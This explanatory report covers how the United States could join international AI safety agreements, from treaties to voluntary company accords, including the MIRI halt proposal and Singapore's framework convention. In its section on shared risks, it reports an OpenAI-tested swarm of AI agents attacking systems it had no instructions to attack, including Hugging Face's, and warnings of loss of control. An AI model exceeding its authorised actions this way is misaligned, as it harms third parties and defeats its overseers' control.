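# US participation in international AI safety agreements: the president, Congress and voluntary company commitments

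## What the United States could join, and the forms its consent can take

International AI safety agreements commit governments to common rules or practices meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They range from summit declarations to legally binding treaties. Most of the companies that build the most capable systems are American, so an agreement without the United States can bind the governments that sign it but gives them little control over those companies. Under the Constitution, the president can make some commitments alone but needs Congress for others. Many of the American commitments made so far have come from companies rather than the government.

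### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Because models keep improving, lawmakers have had to use proxies to identify the most capable ones. US state bills often use the amount of computation that went into training a model, along with its cost or the developer's revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. The European Union sets a lower computing threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models as well. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) instead decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of their hacking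 abilities. A model can therefore be covered by EU rules but not US ones, so negotiators would need to agree on a definition early.

The companies are easier to identify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). All are American except Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

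These companies train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and American firms own most of those too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The estimates miss some of the world's chips, and American owners may keep some of their hardware abroad. But Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than in any other country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so US law reaches both the developers and the companies that supply their computing power.

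The government used that reach in June 2026, when it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. Other governments can set conditions for selling a model in their own markets, but the US government can decide who may use an American model anywhere in the world.

The American lead is short, however. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. In October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open models. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly indicate how far China is behind the United States. If they are about right, rules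 for American companies alone would cover a given level of capability for perhaps half a year before someone else offered it for download.

### What a government can join

A summit declaration is the least demanding option for a government, since it records shared aims and creates no legal duty. Governments have met in a series of AI summits since November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and these summits usually end with a declaration for them to endorse. The hosts have also changed the summits' focus over time. CSIS notes that the Paris meeting in February 2025 was an "Action" summit and the 2026 meeting in India was an "Impact" summit.

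Governments can also pool the work of the public bodies that test AI models. The United States belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science with eight other countries and the European Union. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out that the administration nevertheless stayed in the network. The members dropped "safety" from its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They work on how to measure what a model can do, and they set no rules on what companies may build.

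Bilateral arrangements involve fewer parties and can take up matters that a summit would avoid. The main case is China. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, a mid-2026 briefing, attributes this to the dialogue being run by diplomats and White House generalists, without the agencies that understand frontier models.

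Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. By September the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work in practice.

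A treaty is the most demanding option, but the word has two meanings. In international law it covers any binding agreement between states, whatever its title. In American usage, as *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) explains, it usually means only an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. It is clearer to call the broad class "binding agreements" and the American subset "Article II treaties", after the part of the Constitution that provides for them.

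### A state's promise and a company's promise

A voluntary company commitment is a public promise, not required by law, that a company makes to a government or at a summit. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and twenty companies have joined. CSIS ranks these commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of frontier rules it compared. Their central element is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Five companies have also agreed to let the US government test their models before release.

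The accord of 29 September 2026 sets out steps that technology companies promise to take. President Trump signed it and called it "morally binding", but it is not an international agreement, because no foreign government is a party to it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories, who are leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

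A voluntary commitment applies only to the companies that make it. A state can impose a duty on every developer in its territory, but an international agreement does not automatically do so. Mulligan explains that many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that bind the United States under international law but that American courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to implement them. If the United States agreed to cap the size of training runs through such a provision, OpenAI would have no enforceable duty to comply until Congress passed that law.

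### Four forms of consent

The form the government chooses for a US promise determines whether it is binding and who has to approve it. The table follows the classification in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

| Form | Who must approve | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes |
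| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, on presidential constitutional authority | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president or officials acting for the president; no vote in Congress | No |

An Article II treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator is present. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Presidents have mostly used other kinds of agreement instead. Treaties make up less than 7% of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service.

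Most of the remaining binding agreements are congressional-executive agreements. Brookings (2020) distinguishes two kinds. In the more common kind, Congress passes a statute in advance that lets the executive branch conclude agreements within set limits. In the other, Congress approves a text that the president has already negotiated. The North American Free Trade Agreement was a congressional-executive agreement, so this form can be used for major economic commitments.

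Sole executive agreements can also cover major matters, such as the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. According to the State Department's manual for US negotiators, *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), such an agreement must fall within the president's constitutional authority and must not conflict with valid acts of Congress. The manual also allows agreements based on an earlier treaty, but this would help with AI only where the Senate had already consented to a treaty covering the subject.

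A political commitment creates no duty under international law, though breaking one can have diplomatic consequences. US officials value political commitments because they can be made quickly. In 2025 they told the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, that such commitments give flexibility "with minimal procedural or other requirements", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The State Department must now report significant political commitments to Congress, except those made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. An understanding on military AI could be exempt, depending on the authority under which it is made.

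The State Department's lawyers weigh eight factors when they choose between a treaty and an executive agreement. Several bear directly on AI: whether the agreement involves risks for the whole nation, whether it needs new legislation, and whether the negotiators intend it to affect state laws. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI. The lawyers also consider Congress's preference. No single factor is decisive, and the executive branch keeps wide discretion.

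### Who acts for the executive branch

The president and the White House set the policy, and the State Department controls the procedure. Under its manual, US officials need written authorisation from the Secretary of State or a delegate before opening even exploratory talks on a treaty or other significant agreement. In practice, the Treasury also has an important role in the China dialogue, despite its limited history in AI policy, because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had entrusted to Bessent.

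The government's technical knowledge is mainly in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, but it does not license models and cannot stop a release. The NSA's role comes from the June 2026 order, which invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024.

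The Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know most about frontier models have little power over them, and the powerful agencies know less. That diagnosis predates the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...*). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI. In December the task force agreed dates with the six companies for the steps in the September accord, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

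### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **November 2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **Late 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** Vance addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump orders a voluntary framework for pre-release access to frontier models.
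- **29 September 2026:** Trump and leaders of six AI companies sign a voluntary accord.
- **November 2026:** Bessent announces a Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions.
- **3 December 2026:** The White House publishes deadlines for the steps in the September accord.

### Four views and five disputed points

Americans disagree about which of these instruments to use, if any. Supporters of a binding agreement want the United States to accept legal duties alongside other states. The Trump administration opposes global rules for AI. Others would settle for limited agreements, with China on a few shared dangers or with allies on common practices. Some would leave the matter to voluntary commitments by the companies, because companies know the technology best and can act without waiting for a negotiation.

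Much of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can help answer. The first two are whether a president can commit the country alone, for long enough to matter, and whether Congress is willing to supply the votes. A binding agreement needs one or the other, and observers dispute both. The third is whether the companies keep their word, since relying on them makes sense only if they do. The fourth is how US decisions have changed the AI summits, which is a test of Washington's influence over what other governments will sign. The fifth is what those governments can achieve without the United States, and so how much its absence matters.

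## The case for a binding agreement that includes the United States

Supporters of a binding agreement reason from four premises: severe AI risks cross borders; a country or company that holds back alone falls behind those that do not; the main developers are subject to US law; and countries and companies break unenforced promises under competitive pressure. If all four are true, the rules for frontier AI have to be binding, and the United States has to be a party to them.

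### From shared risks to binding rules

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named three severe risks: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He argued that such risks do not stay within borders (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). This is least true of disruption, since governments can do much about jobs and elections at home.

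Loss of control fits it better. In mid-2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked computer systems it had no instructions to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. The damage was small, and both companies are American, but an attack over the internet could as easily have hit a target abroad. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

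A developer that held back alone would lose its position without removing the danger. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes a statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Countries face the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, they expect the next developer to catch up in a couple of years.

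Companies sometimes slow down on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But delaying one model is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back for years.

American participation matters because US law covers most of the leading developers and their computing power. But a US statute alone would not restrain Chinese developers, so supporters want an international agreement that includes the United States.

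The case for binding rules rests on incentives, because each company has an obvious reason to break a voluntary commitment when it suspects that a competitor will, regardless of how often companies have actually done so. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

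Binding agreements are also hard to enforce. A government can fine a company that breaks national law, but no court can force the United States or China to keep a treaty, so the agreement has to leave each country better off complying than cheating.

### Restrain or race: a worked example

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell gives A's score first.

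| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. Exchanging promises does not help, because it doesn't change the scores.

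Verification can change these incentives if the other country responds to cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. Cheating then brings an average payoff of 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*, while complying brings 3. Mutual restraint is stable once *p* reaches one third, so inspection can work without catching every cheater.

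The more a secret lead is worth, the more cheating inspectors need to catch. If the lead were worth 10 instead of 4, they would need to catch at least 78% of cheating. If sanctions also left a caught cheater with −5 instead of 1, 47% would be enough. Late detection is of little use in any of these cases, since the cheater would already have its lead.

The scores also depend on how dangerous governments think the technology is. If both governments thought the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI, racing alone might be worth only 2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Neither would then gain by racing while the other held back. But racing would still be the better response to a rival that raced, so each would restrain itself only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. Inspectors would then mainly reassure each country that the other was holding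 back. Scher and colleagues expect political will to appear once leaders understand the risk, which in effect means expecting leaders to value winning less.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a proposed agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI, a nonprofit, regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The halt could last decades, and people would go on using existing AI in the meantime.

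The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could expand later. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The central rules would limit the computation used to train a model, which Scher and colleagues count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

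| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

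To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. But they could pass the 10²² reporting threshold in about a week, so inspectors might miss small unreported runs.

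Scher and colleagues make a fairly good case that governments could verify compliance for large training runs, though many people doubt that anyone could verify it at all. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Governments could trace the chips through sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking, so neither would have to trust the other or an international body. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because methods for monitoring chips remotely are still immature.

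The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so after three years of such progress a training run at the ceiling could match one 27 times larger today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI or undermines the monitoring. Research is harder to police than data centres, because a new training method leaves far less physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They list secret state-backed projects among the ways the agreement could fail.

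The coalition could not ignore countries outside the agreement, since one of them might build what the members had given up. It would start by denying them AI chips and the equipment to make them. Sanctions could follow, and then direct action to disrupt a dangerous project. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to a 2025 book on the same danger, reserves large quantities of AI chips for parties to the treaty and gives them 120 days to move the chips into declared facilities. The draft also creates a 15-member council that includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, whereas the MIRI version starts with two countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

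They acknowledged that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that everyone would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. They thought the plan was technically sufficient only if governments adopted it at the time. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the draft probably already needs those more invasive controls.

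### Singapore's framework convention

In his UN speech, Balakrishnan asked governments for much less, proposing that they explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a binding agreement that starts with general duties, such as cooperating, sharing information and meeting regularly. The parties then negotiate separate agreements, called protocols, with more specific obligations, and each country decides whether to join them.

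Starting with a framework convention and adding binding limits later has had mixed results. The United States joined the 1992 UN climate convention, which set no binding national limits on emissions, but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which did. To protect the ozone layer, governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the United States joined both. A framework convention can therefore lead to strict rules that include the United States, but signing the convention does not commit a country to those later rules.

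Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave, but he did not propose a ceiling on training. He suggested that a new institution might take on some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Two days earlier another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, had suggested that countries might first agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication between governments (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Countries with quite different domestic rules could accept all three.

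He also rejected a pause, telling the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with frontier models. Besides thinking a halt infeasible, he opposes it in principle. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling an Asia Society event that he is "not a believer in putting a halt to AI development". He wants the technology to advance with safeguards, and compares it to a fast car that needs good brakes and shared traffic rules.

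Singapore and MIRI also differ over who should be in charge. Balakrishnan wants every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, while Scher and colleagues would start with two governments, each able to block decisions. Singapore's version is more likely to attract small countries, and that same week more than 20 countries and the European Union backed a Norwegian-Finnish call for binding oversight. But general duties would do little to change the scores in the example above, so a government that expected its rival to race would still have reason to race until a protocol added inspections and consequences.

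Either kind of treaty might come too late. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move at a wholly different speed from AI, and the history of arms control gives this worry some support. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. An Article II treaty would also need the Senate's consent.

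Supporters reply that governments need not wait for a complete text. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Once their agreement was in force, the head of its technical body could respond to an emergency by immediately changing a threshold for 30 days, without a new treaty. The IAEA is a precedent for starting early, since governments founded it in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it many of its present tasks.

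These replies show how a first agreement could come quickly, but not how binding limits could. Even the two years between the ozone agreements would be too long if Amodei's warning of 6 to 12 months is accurate. Scher and colleagues instead see the time pressure as a reason to act sooner, because the longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find.

### What AI company leaders asked for

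People inside the companies have accepted part of this argument. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down, and argued that no company or country could do so alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports that the letter did not call for a pause.

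Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, notes that in January he had considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on regardless. His plan has three steps, each with different conditions:

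- **Outside evaluators:** Companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

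He wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead and did not ask for a halt to training. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, added that the government should block sales of the most advanced chips to China and pass a law that requires tests of frontier models and lets the government block unsafe ones.

Other leaders made brief statements of agreement within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised access for outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote, "Dario is right." *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said days earlier that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. It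 also reports that some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

These statements are good evidence that the companies see a collective problem, but weaker evidence of what they would accept, because a firm that promises to slow down if everyone else does has given up nothing yet. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to carrying out the proposals. Critics also saw the proposals as self-interested. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of seeking to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, and Karpf observed that Anthropic had not delayed its stock market listing despite Amodei's concern.

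Amodei restated his limits at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", proposed US legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and again called for both talks with China and export controls. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He names the MIRI agreement as one possible model. He would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

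Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and American law might provide that time while keeping the country ahead of China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably require China to slow down as well.

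## The US administration's case against global AI rules

The Trump administration accepts that AI can be dangerous but does not want international bodies to manage the danger. US law already covers most frontier AI companies, and the administration's case starts from this fact, which supporters of a treaty also rely on. Officials argue that a global regime would slow these companies down and give rival states a say over their work, while adding little safety.

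### From Paris to Shenzhen

The administration first stated this view in full in Vice President Vance's Paris speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. But he did not oppose every international rule, and asked for regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him acknowledging that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

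Five months later, in *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House built its foreign policy on AI around exports and competition with China. It wanted other countries to use American chips, models and standards, and it wanted to keep the best chips from adversaries. The White House supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" in the plan, but complains that too many efforts at the UN, the G7, the OECD and elsewhere have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprints much of the plan with comments by the center's researchers.

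Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control of AI, according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He named "so-called existential risk" as one of several "ideological fixations" that he said hinder progress. He also argued that overregulation encourages centralisation, which makes it easier to use AI for tyranny. In a separate statement at the UN that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

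Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, gave the fullest version of the argument from sovereignty. He told the governments meeting in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and advised them against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". If every agreement is one or the other, none is worth joining. But Kratsios did not discuss the common kind of agreement in which countries give up some freedom of action because others give up the same, as the nuclear powers did when they limited their arsenals.

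President Trump repeated this position to Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, though news reports differ on his wording. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include American regulation. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) report that he opposed "globalist" efforts, which fits better with his officials' earlier arguments. Trump also called AI "almost completely good" and wanted governments to be very careful with its "bad elements".

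### How much changed after Biden

The Biden administration took the opposite view. When it presented its AI policy, Harris said that "technology with global impact requires global action" (Biden and Harris, 2023). She planned to use the upcoming Bletchley Park summit to apply existing international rules and norms and, where necessary, build support for new ones.

Most of the agreements that followed were non-binding. Michael Depp of CNAS points out that the United States proposed some of the "vague codes of conduct" that the Action Plan criticises, including a political declaration on the military use of AI. The US government had long been sceptical of enforceable UN rules, and Depp considers the plan "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". The main binding agreement is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights. The Biden administration signed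 it, but the United States did not become a party, which would have required ratification.

| | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Endorsed the Bletchley declaration | Did not join the Paris statement; signed the Delhi declaration |
| Binding agreements | Signed the Council of Europe convention | Rejects global governance of AI |
| International testing network | Helped to found it | Stayed in it after members dropped "safety" from the name |
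| Frontier developers at home | Ordered mandatory reports on the largest models | Revoked that order; asks for voluntary early access |
| AI chips abroad | Proposed worldwide limits on access | Revoked those limits; imposes narrower ones |

Depp is right about treaties but understates the change at home. In an executive order of October 2023, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models, including their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Depp also wrote two months before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, noticed a different American tone there.

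The administration has been more flexible in practice than its speeches suggest. Brookings notes that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi declaration, at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. Signing was consistent with opposing binding rules, but harder to reconcile with his advice to stay out of symbolic efforts.

### Early rules and the companies that gain from them

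Complying with regulation costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers than a small one. In Paris, Vance gave the example of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He said some smaller firms face endless legal bills or the risk of huge fines, while others block European users. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, and wanted governments to check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Kratsios extended the argument to developing countries. He said in New Delhi that a policy focused on "speculative risks" keeps them from taking a full part in the AI economy and "entrenches incumbents".

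It is reasonable to suspect that AI rules would favour incumbents, especially since the heads of the leading companies began asking for a slower pace in September 2026. But the effect depends on whom the rules cover. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas a frontier rule can be limited to developers above a certain revenue or amount of computation. Such a rule would exclude nearly every startup and put the cost on the incumbents, though it could still discourage a challenger about to cross the threshold. Incumbents also have influence under self-regulation, because the six companies that signed the September accord include the country's largest frontier developers.

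The industry's growth has also weakened the claim that it is too young to regulate. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with more than half of it in the United States. A year later, Kratsios reported that the four largest American AI companies alone planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Vance credited American investment to an open regulatory environment, and he may be partly right. Still, moderate rules seem unlikely to kill an industry that has grown much faster than the estimate he cited.

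Kratsios and Janet Egan of CNAS both use nuclear power as a warning, but draw opposite lessons from it. Kratsios argues that fear led governments to abandon a technology that could have been a foundation for abundance. Egan, commenting on the Action Plan's proposals for responding to AI accidents, says that "a couple of major incidents undermined decades of progress", so an industry that wants to keep growing needs to avoid accidents. Kratsios partly agrees, having named lack of trust as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America and said that frameworks to protect the public, including regulation, were necessary to earn trust.

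He would write those rules for particular uses and sectors. That approach works when a hospital or bank adopts an AI system, because regulators already supervise those institutions. It works less well for a general-purpose model that causes harm during testing, before anyone has applied it to a particular use.

### Who would steer an international body

The administration's second worry is that rivals would capture any global regulator. The Action Plan gives the example of Chinese companies trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Another example came in the Security Council debate of September 2025, when China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. He also told governments to reject "decoupling" and to remove "artificially imposed technological barriers", which in practice means American export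 controls. If China had a full say in a global body, it would probably use the body to attack those controls.

However, the UN could not force the United States to drop them. At that meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres described the UN's two new AI initiatives, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue meant to "connect science, policy and practice". Neither can regulate a company. The United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. America's rivals do not always agree, either. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council should be discussing AI in general and complained that Western states had too many seats there.

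Defenders of the administration can reply that rules influence companies beyond the places where they have legal force. McBride and Thierer, two critics of AI treaties, mention the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU regulation to spread worldwide. A standard that most countries adopted could become a condition for selling AI there, even without Washington's agreement.

That is a good argument for taking part in international bodies, and the Action Plan partly reflects it. The law firm Steptoe reads the plan as calling for strong American participation, because China might otherwise take America's place. Kratsios's later speeches suggested the opposite. Foreign governments therefore cannot easily tell whether the United States wants to shape international standards or stop them.

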